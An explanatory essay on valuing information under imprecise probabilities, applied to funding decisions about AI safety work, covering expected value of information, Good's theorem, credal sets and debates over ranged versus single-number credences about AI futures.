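# The Value of Information When Probabilities About AI Futures Are Ranges

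## How information is valued, with one probability and with a range

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning something before choosing. Health economists use it to decide which medical research to fund. Ecologists use it to decide what to monitor, with several examples in *Using social values in the prioritization of research*. The usual calculation starts from one probability for each way the world might be. On some questions, though, the evidence may support only a range, such as 40% to 80%. Many people think this is true of questions about advanced AI, such as how fast it will develop or whether a given safety effort will help. With only a range, the usual calculation no longer gives a single answer, and the value of a study varies across the range or depends on the rule the decision-maker uses to choose.

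### Expected value and the value of information

An option's expected value is the average of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Write s for a state of the world (one of the ways things might be), P(s) for its probability, and V(a, s) for how good it is to take option a when s is the true state. Then

EV(a) = Σₛ P(s) V(a, s)

and the standard theory tells the decision-maker to take the option for which this number is highest.

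Perfect information reveals the true state before the choice. A person who is about to receive it does not yet know which state it will reveal, but does know that they will then take the best option for that state. So they can average those best outcomes over the states. Subtracting the value of the best option available now gives the expected value of perfect information:

EVPI = Σₛ P(s) maxₐ V(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) V(a, s)

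Here maxₐ means the highest value any option achieves. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, describes the difference as a loss from uncertainty, the amount a decision-maker expects to lose by having to choose too early.

Real studies reveal less. A study produces some result e, and the result changes the probability of each state from P(s) to P(s | e), the probability of s given e. The decision-maker then takes whichever option looks best in the light of e. The expected value of sample information averages over the results the study might produce:

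EVSI = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) V(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) V(a, s)

Neither quantity includes the cost of the research. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) explain in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* that a study is worth funding if its EVSI exceeds its cost, and that the best sample size is the one with the largest difference between the two. The EVPI is the most that any study on the question can be worth, so a study that costs more than the EVPI is not worth funding, however well designed it is.

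### A funder with one probability

Suppose a funder is deciding whether to support a programme intended to make advanced AI safer. Supporting it is worth +10 if it helps and −10 if it backfires, for instance by speeding up the technology its founders wanted to slow down. Not funding it is worth 0. The units are arbitrary, but the cost of any research has to be in the same units.

Suppose first that the funder gives the programme a 0.6 probability of helping. Funding it is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Not funding it is worth 0, so without further information the funder should fund it. With perfect information, the funder would fund the programme only if it was going to help, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Perfect information is therefore worth 6 − 2 = 4.

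Now let the funder commission a study that is right 80% of the time. If the programme would help, the study comes out favourable with probability 0.8, and if the programme would backfire, it comes out unfavourable with probability 0.8. A favourable result has a total probability of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. In 0.48 of that 0.56 the programme really would help, so a favourable result raises the probability of helping from 0.6 to about 0.86. An unfavourable result has probability 0.44 and lowers the probability of helping to 0.12 / 0.44, or about 0.27. The value of each option after each result follows:

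| | Favourable result (probability 0.56) | Unfavourable result (probability 0.44) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | 7.14 | −4.55 | 2 |
| Do not fund | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best option for each result | 7.14 | 0 | 4 |

A funder expects 4 by following the study and 2 by ignoring it, so the study is worth 2, half as much as perfect information.

Counting only the cases in which the study changes the funder's decision gives the same figure. Without the study the funder would pay for the programme, so only an unfavourable result changes the decision, by stopping the grant. The probability that the result is unfavourable and correct is 0.32, and the funder then avoids a loss of 10, which adds 3.2 to the study's value. The probability that the result is unfavourable and wrong is 0.12, and the funder then gives up a gain of 10, which subtracts 1.2 and leaves a value of 2.

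Even an accurate study is valuable only if its result could change the decision. If the study were right only 60% of the time, an unfavourable result would lower the probability of helping to exactly 0.5, where funding and not funding are equally good. The study would then be worth nothing to this funder, even though it provides some evidence. Above 60%, each additional percentage point of accuracy adds 0.1 to the study's value, which reaches 4 at 100%, when the study provides perfect information.

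### Good's theorem

If the study cost nothing, the funder should take it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved more generally that free evidence never lowers expected value for someone with one probability function. He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide than one based on less, if both are correct relative to their own evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of Good's argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician, and lists further versions in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

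The table above is a small example of the proof that Bradley and Steele (2016) give in *Can free evidence be bad?* for any number of options and results. Each row is an option, each column is a possible result, and each cell holds the expected value of that option given that result. Choosing without the evidence means committing to one row, so the best available value is the highest figure in the "Average" column. Choosing with the evidence means taking the best cell in each column, and its value is the average of those cells. That average is always at least as high as the average for any single row.

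Each cell contributes g(a, e), which is P(e) times the expected value of option a given e. The value of choosing after the evidence is Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e), and the value of choosing before it is maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e). The two expressions differ only in the order of summing and maximising. If a* is the best option without the evidence, the best cell in every column is at least as good as the cell for a*, because a* is one of the options. Summing over the columns shows that choosing after the evidence is worth at least as much as choosing before it. In the funder's case, a* is funding, which contributes 4 and −2. Replacing the −2 with 0 raises the total from 2 to 4, which is the whole gain.

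In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the informed decision-maker to a government that can set a separate tax regime in each of fifty states. It can still choose the same regime for every state, so it cannot do worse than a government that must set one regime for all of them.

The gain is strictly positive whenever there is some chance of a result that would make the currently best option no longer best, but it is only a gain in expectation. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that the theorem is less obvious than it looks, because true evidence can mislead. If the funder abandons a good programme after an unfavourable study, it has learnt something true, the study's result, but is worse off for it. The theorem holds because, by the funder's own probabilities, the benefit from helpful results outweighs the harm from misleading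 ones.

The proof depends on several assumptions, and each of them can fail in practice.

The evidence has to be free in a broad sense. Ahmed and Salow count money, time and lost opportunities as costs. Bradley and Steele add cases where the knowledge itself spoils the outcome, as when a friend reveals the end of a novel.

Gathering the evidence must also not change the options or their outcomes. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it. A funder's study would break the condition if it took so long that the programme's staff left before it finished. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that information can also reduce welfare through the way other people respond to its acquisition.

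The decision-maker has to update by conditionalization, which means adopting P(s | e) as their new probability for s on learning e and nothing more, as the funder did in moving from 0.6 to 0.86. They must then choose the option with the highest expected value, and be sure in advance that they will do both. Skyrms gives the example of a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst option available. Looking first has no guaranteed benefit for such a person. Good used Savage's version of expected value, which also assumes that the probabilities of the states do not depend on the act chosen. Skyrms shows that the theorem fails in Richard Jeffrey's rival theory, where choosing an act can itself count as evidence about the state.

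Finally, the possible results must form a fixed list of which exactly one is true. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose hand can point in any of 60 directions. A glance tells the observer only that the hand is within one position of its true position. If the hand points at 53, the observer learns that it points at 52, 53 or 54, two of which are even. So a glance always makes "even" seem more likely when the true position is odd, and "odd" when it is even. Someone who can pay 60 cents for a bet on either, with a payout of one dollar, does better not to look, because they would buy neither bet without looking and the losing one after looking. This happens because what the observer would learn at neighbouring positions overlaps. The funder's study has no such overlap, because its result is either favourable or unfavourable and the funder can tell which.

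London and Mohseni also require the probabilities to be countably additive and proper, which matters only when there are infinitely many states. They note that the theorem can fail for someone who, like the funder, has a set of probabilities instead of one, as Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in 2008.

### From one probability to a range

Suppose that instead of 0.6, the funder's evidence supports only a range from 0.4 to 0.8 for the probability of helping, perhaps because experts disagree or because there are few comparable past programmes. The funder then has an imprecise credence, a degree of belief in the form of a range. The funder's credal set is the set of all probability distributions that the evidence allows. With two states, one number p determines each distribution, so this credal set consists of every p from 0.4 to 0.8. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty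 using imprecise probabilities*, notes that a credal set can represent both ordinary probability, when it has a single member, and complete ignorance, when it contains every possible distribution.

A credal set assigns no weights to the probabilities in its range, so the funder can't average them into one. A funder who thought all values between 0.4 and 0.8 equally likely could average them to 0.6 and use that as a single probability.

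Economists call uncertainty about which probabilities are right "ambiguity", as opposed to "risk", where the probabilities are known. Pettigrew recounts an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg that involves both. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Betting on red is a risk, with a one-third chance of winning, while betting on black is ambiguous, because the chance could be anything from zero to two thirds. Ellsberg found that people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both preferences, since the first requires it to be below one third and the second requires it to be above. The usual explanation is that people prefer bets whose odds they know.

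The value of funding to the funder is now 20p − 10, which is −2 at p = 0.4, 0 at p = 0.5 and 6 at p = 0.8. Not funding is worth 0 whatever p is, so funding is the better option when p is above 0.5 and the worse option when p is below it. Troffaes gives a similar case with a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%. Of six possible bets, one is best if the chance of heads is below two fifths, another if it is between two fifths and two thirds, and a third if it is above two thirds. Troffaes calls it arbitrary to pick one number from such a range and maximise expected value with it. The same objection applies to a funder who picks 0.6 because it is the midpoint.

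In both formulas above, P appears on each side of the minus sign. As Iskandar puts it, a single probability measure "plays two roles": it ranks the options, and it supplies the weights for averaging over what might be learnt. A credal set by itself does neither. It does not rank the options because funding may be worth −2 or 6, so the funder has no single current best choice and no single baseline from which to measure a gain. It does not supply the weights because the funder cannot say how likely each finding is. The chance of a favourable result from the 80% study lies anywhere from 0.44 to 0.68, and the value of choosing with perfect information lies anywhere from 4 to 8.

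Iskandar distinguishes two quantities that can replace the single figure. The first is the envelope, the lowest and highest ordinary value of information across all distributions in the credal set. It measures how much the usual answer depends on the distribution, but does not determine which option to choose. The second is the value of the information to someone who follows a particular rule for choosing under a range. It is the score of the best plan for responding to the study's results minus the score of the best fixed choice, with both scored by that rule.

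### Rules for choosing under a range

Five rules dominate the discussion. Each of them agrees with ordinary expected-value maximisation when the credal set has only one member.

| Rule | What the decision-maker does |
|---|---|
| Worst-case rule (Γ-maximin, or maxmin expected utility) | Choose the option whose lowest expected value across the credal set is highest. |
| Minimax regret | Choose the option whose largest shortfall from a benchmark, across the credal set, is smallest. |
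| Weighted rule | Choose the option with the highest weighted average of its lowest and highest expected values, where the weight expresses an attitude to ambiguity. |
| Maximality | Treat an option as permissible unless some single alternative has higher expected value under every distribution in the credal set. |
| E-admissibility | Treat an option as permissible only if it is the best available under at least one distribution in the credal set. |

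E-admissibility is at least as strict as maximality. An E-admissible option is best under some distribution, so no rival beats it under all of them, and it is therefore also maximal. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) also includes this relation.

The worst-case, regret and weighted rules assign a number to each option and to each plan for using a study, so each rule gives a definite value for information. Maximality and E-admissibility only sort options into permissible and impermissible. A decision-maker who uses either of them to value a study also needs a convention for choosing among the permissible options, or for reporting a value when several remain, and Iskandar does not supply one.

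## Why probabilities about AI futures may be ranges, and the case for single numbers

A range like the funder's 0.4 to 0.8 can arise because informed forecasters disagree, because several models fit the same evidence, or because the funder has not thought of some of the outcomes that matter. Critics argue that a person in any of these positions can still choose a single number, and will make better decisions by doing so.

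### Disagreement among forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May whose respondents included AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert forecast for the date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster's date was 2047.

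The 26 years between 2039 and 2065 reflect uncertainty within a typical expert's own forecast, which a single probability distribution can represent without a credal set. Experts also disagree with each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the questions put to the panel, disagreement between experts and uncertainty within each expert's forecasts each accounted for about half of the total variation.

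Some of this disagreement is about definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares two questions from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Even with one definition, the framing of the question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. But definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

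A further complication is that the panel's AGI question asks about a future vote. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises another of the panel's questions, which asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" to describe AI progress in 2030. The post argues that the published report wrongly presented these predictions of colleagues' votes as the probability of rapid progress. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but an expert's answer still depends partly on how they expect other panellists to vote.

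The funder can turn disagreement into a credal set by including the distribution of every forecaster whose view the evidence does not rule out. Suppose one credible forecaster gives the programme a 0.4 chance of helping and another gives it 0.8, and the funder has no grounds for trusting either more. The set then contains both numbers and, as it is usually constructed, every number between them.

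A range can also come from forecasts that depend on something else that is uncertain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 2% chance of a global AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. A catastrophe here means the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Someone who accepts both figures but has no estimate of how likely rapid progress is has a range of 2% to 10%, assuming intermediate progress carries an intermediate risk. Since both figures are medians, the range doesn't reflect disagreement between experts.

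### Models that fit the same evidence

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model can complete half the time. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and an exponential curve fits its data closely. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that eventually flattens, to METR's results for 15 leading models. Their curve is steepest on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth was already starting to slow. The sigmoid had a much smaller squared error than METR's curve, but Ge and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly because METR fitted its curve by a different criterion. They conclude that the data alone cannot rule out either exponential or sigmoid growth.

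Their data stopped in November 2025, and later results are evidence against an early plateau. METR also measures the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the best result on this measure was 1.5 hours as of 20 April 2026. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. New data can therefore make one curve less plausible, but the curves that still fit may diverge just as widely over the next decade.

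Uncertain inputs can produce a wide range even when the form of a model is fixed. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, estimates when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Its simplest version uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work, and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. One author's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That author also considers a survey of Anthropic's staff that gave an average uplift of 4, and treats 1.04, from a METR study, as a rough lower bound. With the other inputs unchanged, a present uplift of 4 gives about 13 months and one of 1.04 gives about 44.

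Different methods can also agree. The same author got nearly the same date from uplift, company revenue and METR's task lengths. This is some reason to narrow the range, but not a strong one, because one person guessed the inputs to all three.

Like each forecaster, each model that the evidence doesn't rule out adds a probability distribution to the credal set, and so does each defensible choice of inputs.

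### Unawareness

Forecasters and models assign probabilities to outcomes that somebody has already described. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, considers outcomes that nobody has described, or that people understand only in outline. His argument applies to impartial altruists, who give weight to effects on everyone, however distant in space or time.

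DiGiovanni starts from a list of broad hypotheses about the future, such as "misaligned superintelligence takes over", plus a catch-all for everything not on the list. Each hypothesis covers many specific futures. In one, the superintelligence fills the reachable universe with paperclips. In another, it leaves humans 1% of that universe. One defensible distribution might give these two futures weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another might reverse them. If the paperclip future is worth 0 and the other is worth 1, the broad hypothesis is worth 0.2 under the first distribution and 0.8 under the second. He repeats this for every hypothesis and calculates an option's expected value under each distribution, which gives a set of expected values instead of one.

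On this account, a person can have an exact probability for each broad hypothesis and still have a range overall, because the weights within each hypothesis remain open. The catch-all is even harder to assess, because people find new considerations through their interests, reading and conversations, and the ones they know about may be a biased sample. A bias towards action would lead them to think of more arguments for a programme, while some kinds of risk aversion would lead them to think of more against it. DiGiovanni sees no way to tell which bias is larger, and therefore no basis for assuming that they cancel out.

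### The argument from arbitrariness

DiGiovanni's central claim is that a single number is arbitrary when neither the evidence nor any principle of reasoning favours it over its neighbours. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument in three premises:

- To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to think that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
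- If the person's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no reason to expect that idealised self to rank either action higher, or to rank them equally.
- People's understanding of the total consequences of their actions is in fact that coarse.

It follows that impartial altruism gives no reason to prefer one action over another. Other values, such as honesty or compassion, can still guide the choice. DiGiovanni also exempts everyday decisions, where people understand the mechanisms and have a record of success. He extends the conclusion to research into which action is better.

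Having no ranking between two options is different from having a tie. If the funder gave the programme exactly a 0.5 chance of helping, the options would be tied, and raising the benefit of success from 10 to 10.1 would make funding the better choice. With a range from 0.4 to 0.8, the same improvement raises the lowest expected value only from −2 to −1.96, so funding still has a negative expected value under some probabilities in the credal set and a positive one under others.

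### A safety programme with an uncertain sign

DiGiovanni illustrates the argument with a technical AI safety programme. In his model the future can settle into one of four conditions. AI systems that have disempowered humanity may lock in their values, relatively benevolent or relatively malevolent humans may lock in theirs, or something else may happen. If Δp(h) is the programme's effect on the probability of condition h, and V(h) is the value of the future under h, then

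net effect = Σₕ Δp(h) V(h)

The four changes in probability must sum to zero. DiGiovanni guesses that the programme changes the chance of the AI lock-in by between −0.02 and +0.01. The programme may reduce this chance as intended, but it may also speed up AI development or make companies complacent. He estimates the value of a future under such AI systems at between 0 and 1, one under benevolent humans at between 0.2 and 2, and "something else" at between −0.2 and 1.5.

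He then works through three pairs of cases from within these ranges. The table gives the main assumption that differs within each pair.

| Assumption that differs | Favourable case | Net effect | Unfavourable case | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a future under benevolent humans | 2.0 | +0.0058 | 0.2 | −0.0122 |
| Change in the chance of an AI lock-in | −0.005 | +0.0005 | +0.005 | −0.0045 |
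| Change in the chance of a benevolent human lock-in | +0.002 | +0.0010 | +0.0004 | −0.0003 |

In the first pair, the programme succeeds in cutting the chance of an AI lock-in by 0.02. That future has a value of 0.7, so the cut lowers expected value by 0.014. Half of the probability removed goes to benevolent humans, which raises expected value by 0.02 if their future is worth 2 but by only 0.002 if it is worth 0.2. A further 0.001 of probability goes to malevolent humans, whose future is worth −0.2, and the rest goes to outcomes worth 0.

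A reader may reject that unfavourable case because it makes a future under benevolent humans worse than one under AI systems that disempowered them. The other two pairs do not assume this, since in both the benevolent future is worth 0.6 and the AI future is worth 0 or 0.1. The programme does harm in the second pair because it takes probability from other futures worth 0.5, and in the third because most of the probability it frees goes to futures worth −0.2.

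DiGiovanni's model shows that anyone who accepts ranges like these cannot infer that the programme's total effect is positive from its good intentions, or even from its success at its immediate task. The funder's choice between +10 and −10 is a simpler case of the same problem. DiGiovanni says he made up the numbers in the model, because he thinks nobody has grounds for more exact ones, so the model cannot show that the programme might really backfire on balance.

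### Elga's pair of bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational credences must be sharp, meaning single numbers. He imagines someone who knows they will be offered two bets on a hypothesis H, one right after the other. The first pays $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The second loses $10 if H is true and pays $15 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so it would be irrational to refuse both.

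If the person has a single probability p for H, the first bet is worth 25p − 10 dollars and the second is worth 15 − 25p. The first is worth taking when p is above 0.4 and the second when p is below 0.6, so at least one is always worth taking. If the person's credence is a range from 0.3 to 0.7, each bet is worth anywhere from −$2.50 to $7.50. Refusing either bet seems permissible when each is considered separately, so the person may refuse both and end up with nothing.

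A defender of ranges could add a rule that anyone who refuses the first bet must take the second. Elga objects that refusing the first bet doesn't change the second bet's odds or payoffs, which are all that matter to someone who cares only about money and values every dollar equally.

Bradley and Steele replied in 2014 that Elga asks too much of rationality. In their view, a person should make the best decision they can at each moment, and a standard that compares whole sequences of choices doesn't help someone partway through one. They also deny that the earlier choice must be irrelevant to the later one. Their point about sequences is not very convincing here, because the person can foresee the loss before the first bet. But the person can also compare all four combinations of choices in advance. Taking both bets is worth $5 more than taking neither under every distribution in the credal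 set, so a person with a range can rule out refusing both, provided they then keep to the plan.

Keeping to a plan means letting past choices affect present ones, which Elga rejects. Johan Gustafsson makes a related argument that a person who cannot compare some options can be led through a series of trades that leaves them worse off. DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes a choice should never depend on options the person has already passed up. He finds that assumption much less plausible than his own first premise. Elga's bets therefore show a disadvantage of credal ranges for people who choose one step at a time, but they do not show how to arrive at a single probability for a question about AI.

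### Resilience instead of ranges

Gregory Lewis and Carl Shulman, who both write on the long-run effects of present decisions, object to ranges on more practical grounds. They hold that when people call their uncertainty deep, what matters is how far their credence would move if they investigated. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis 2023) gives the example of an estimate of 0.37. Lewis argues that someone very unsure of this estimate should still report 0.37 and add that an hour's thought might raise or lower it by a factor of two, since rounding it to "roughly 0.4" only discards information.

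The funder's calculation with one probability already includes resilience, since the 60% study was worth nothing because it could not move the funder's 0.6 below 0.5. Shulman accepts that having investigated a credence very little can be a good reason to delay and learn more, but denies that this makes the credence a range.

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, uses this idea to argue for research. Nobody can find out whether making a donation a moment later would eventually cause a hurricane, so that uncertainty is resilient and not worth studying. But his view on whether economic growth in poorer countries is good for the long-term future is fragile, because he expects that an hour or a decade of thought would change his estimate. He recommends prioritizing questions by how much they matter and how far study would improve the answer.

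Lewis also cites forecasters' records. In December 2017, after almost no research, he gave a 10% chance that before 2019 another European Union member would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone. None did, and his error score was 0.02, on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.5. Someone with a wide enough range of probabilities could not have said whether to take an even-odds bet against the referendum. Lewis averaged about 0.23 over all his forecasts, while the median forecaster averaged about 0.32 on the same questions. He adds that rounding forecasts into broad bands makes them less accurate, especially for the best forecasters. Shulman, quoted by DiGiovanni, likewise says that "coarsening credences leads to worse decisions and predictions".

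DiGiovanni replies that the claim that precise credences lead to better decisions on average begs the question. A critic who makes this claim has to choose which decision problems to average over and how much weight to give each, and that choice is itself a precise probability distribution. The reply has some force for decisions in general, but less against forecasting scores, which compare predictions with what happened.

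His stronger reply is that success at short-range political questions may not carry over to forecasting long-run consequences. Nobody has direct evidence that intuitions about total long-run consequences are accurate, and biases in how people come across new considerations may skew those intuitions in a particular direction. Lewis argues that both kinds of forecasting involve long chains of doubtful inference and differ only in degree. But Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check anyone's calibration against.

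DiGiovanni also denies that his ranges represent uncertainty about a number a person would reach with more thought. He thinks there may be no such number. In the funder's case, someone who cannot justify 0.6 will also struggle to justify an exact forecast of where a study would move it. The concept of resilience works well for describing a credence that research could improve, but it assumes a starting number that defenders of ranges say the evidence does not justify.

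### Whether the range is wide enough to matter

A person can accept ranges and still think that AI safety work is clearly worthwhile. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill take this position in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, they claim that on every distribution in any reasonable credal set, work to reduce AI risk saves more than 0.001 lives per $100, or one life per $100,000. If they are right, the work is good on every distribution in the set, although how good it is varies.

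DiGiovanni replies that this understates the ways such work could backfire, especially through outcomes nobody has thought of. Greaves and MacAskill have also argued that unawareness is no more of an obstacle than ordinary uncertainty, because in both cases people lack information but can still weigh the possibilities. DiGiovanni answers that people can weigh outcomes they can specify, but that unawareness leaves the outcomes themselves unspecified.

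The dispute depends on whether a reasonable credal set includes a distribution on which the work does net harm. DiGiovanni's model includes several, but he guessed its inputs, so it cannot show that those distributions are reasonable. Greaves and MacAskill's claim, at least in the passage he quotes, is also a judgement about what is reasonable, not a calculation.

### Choosing the width

A small change at one end of a range can settle a decision. If the lower end of the funder's range were 0.51 instead of 0.4, funding would be the better choice under every distribution, but at 0.49 it would not. Lewis objects more generally that people have only a vague idea of what their own credal set is or should be, that many different sets describe their uncertainty equally well, and that a single extra member can turn a clear recommendation into no recommendation. He quotes the philosopher Andreas Mogensen,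 who defends ranges wide enough to prevent a comparison between two charities and concedes that his case rests largely on intuition. Lewis thinks single probabilities have the same problem to a lesser degree. If a funder's single probability drops from 0.6 to 0.59, the programme's expected value falls from 2 to 1.8 and the funder makes the same choice.

DiGiovanni grants that the exact endpoints of a range are arbitrary too, and calls his model only the least bad way to represent a vague state of mind. He treats options as incomparable if the comparison between them changes with arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Otherwise, the exact endpoints make no difference.

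A funder who surveys experts still has to make this judgement. The gap between the most extreme answers can only grow as a panel gets larger, even though more experts usually bring more evidence. A survey also shows how many experts hold each view, and those counts could be used as weights in an average, whereas a credal set has no weights. Some experts may have answered a different question from the rest, or made a mistake that the funder can identify. Experts who share the same data and blind spots may also agree closely on a number that the evidence does not support, in which case the credal set should be wider than the spread of their answers.

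A forecast belongs in the credal set if the evidence gives no good reason to exclude it, whether or not anyone on a panel holds it. A funder whose advisers say 0.4 and 0.8 might find a flaw in one adviser's reasoning and drop that figure, or have grounds to trust both advisers equally and use the average, 0.6. The range from 0.4 to 0.8 is appropriate only if the funder can do neither.

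## How much the ordinary value of information varies across the range

A funder whose probability ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 can still use the ordinary formulas for the value of information by applying them to one distribution at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a set of distributions like this, called a credal set, to a committee whose members each hold one of them. Each member can calculate what a study is worth by their own probabilities, and the study's value ranges from the lowest of their answers to the highest.

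### The envelope for the funder

With perfect information the funder expects 10p, and without it the higher of 20p − 10 and 0. Subtracting the second amount from the first leaves 10p when p is below 0.5 and 10(1 − p) when p is above it, so

EVPI(p) = min{10p, 10(1 − p)}

The study that is right 80% of the time is worth 2 less than a perfect study. It is wrong 20% of the time whether the programme helps or backfires, and each mistake leaves the funder 10 worse off, through either a missed gain or a loss. This holds for every p from 0.2 to 0.8. Outside that range, the study is worth nothing because the funder would do better to ignore it.

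| Probability that the programme helps | Best choice now | Value of that choice | Perfect information | 80% study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Do not fund | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | Either | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.6 | Fund | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.7 | Fund | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | Fund | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Across the range, the value of perfect information therefore varies from 2 to 5, and the value of the study varies from 0 to 3. Both are highest at 0.5, which is inside the range, and lowest at 0.8.

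De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, explain both facts. Information is worth most to someone undecided between options, because even a small change in their probabilities then settles the choice. They also define a "confidence set", the set of probabilities at which every option that is best now would still be best. Information has positive value only if it might move the decision-maker's probability outside this set. For a funder at 0.8, the confidence set runs from 0.5 to 1. An unfavourable result from the 80% study lowers the funder's probability to exactly 0.5, where funding is still as good as not funding, so the study is worth nothing.

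A more accurate study would have a higher envelope. One that was right 90% of the time would make half as many mistakes and be worth between 1 and 4. A study of this kind must be right more than 80% of the time to have positive value across the whole range.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that lowest and highest values do not fully represent a credal set, and the two ends of an envelope likewise do not fully describe how the value of information varies. Perfect information is worth 2 more than the study at every p in the range, but someone who knew only their ranges, 2 to 5 and 0 to 3, might conclude that perfect information could be worth anything from 1 less than the study to 5 more. A funder comparing two research projects should therefore calculate the difference between their values under each distribution, then find the lowest and highest differences.

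### Finding the two ends

The funder's problem has a single unknown probability, so it is easy to check every value, but this is harder in models with many uncertain inputs. An analyst usually starts with a short list of distributions, called generators, and takes the credal set to be those distributions and all their mixtures (weighted averages). Iskandar proves that calculating the value of perfect information for the generators alone always gives the correct lower end of the envelope but can miss the upper end.

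The proof uses each option's shortfall, which is how much worse the option turns out than the best option for the true state. Funding falls short by 10 if the programme backfires, and not funding falls short by 10 if it helps. Their expected shortfalls are 10(1 − p) and 10p, and the value of perfect information is the smaller of the two. The same is true with any number of options and states. If D(a, s) is the shortfall of option a in state s, then

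EVPI(P) = minₐ Σₛ P(s) D(a, s)

This restates the formula from the first section. Perfect information removes the shortfall of the option the decision-maker would otherwise have chosen, which is the one with the smallest expected shortfall.

Each expected shortfall is a straight line when plotted against p. The value of perfect information is the lower edge of these lines, so it is concave, which means it never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. Its value under a mixture of two generators is therefore never below the lower of their two values, and its minimum over the whole set must occur at a generator. The maximum may occur at a mixture, often one where two options tie.

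Iskandar finds the maximum with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which the goal and the constraints are all linear. Let wₖ be the weight on generator k, and let Dₖₐ be the expected shortfall of option a under that generator. The program is then to

maximise t, subject to t ≤ Σₖ wₖ Dₖₐ for every option a, Σₖ wₖ = 1 and every wₖ ≥ 0

The funder has two generators, 0.4 and 0.8. At 0.4 the expected shortfalls are 6 for funding and 4 for not funding, and at 0.8 they are 2 and 8. Putting weight w on 0.4 and the rest on 0.8 gives 2 + 4w for funding and 8 − 4w for not funding. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at w = 0.75, where both are 5. That mixture has p = 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5, which matches the table. If the funder had checked only the generators, it would have found values of 4 and 2 and reported an upper end of 4 instead of 5.

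The figure of 4 is a mistake only if mixtures belong in the credal set. If 0.4 and 0.8 come from two advisers, neither adviser believes 0.5. *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* describes a "convex Bayesian", who accepts every mixture of the given distributions as a permissible way to resolve the conflict between them. An analyst who treats the distributions as separate scenarios, one of which must be correct, should leave the mixtures out. The funder is closer to the convex Bayesian, because someone who cannot rule out either 0.4 or 0.8 has little reason to rule out 0.5.

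Iskandar also gives a limit on how wide the envelope for perfect information can be:

highest EVPI − lowest EVPI ≤ L × d

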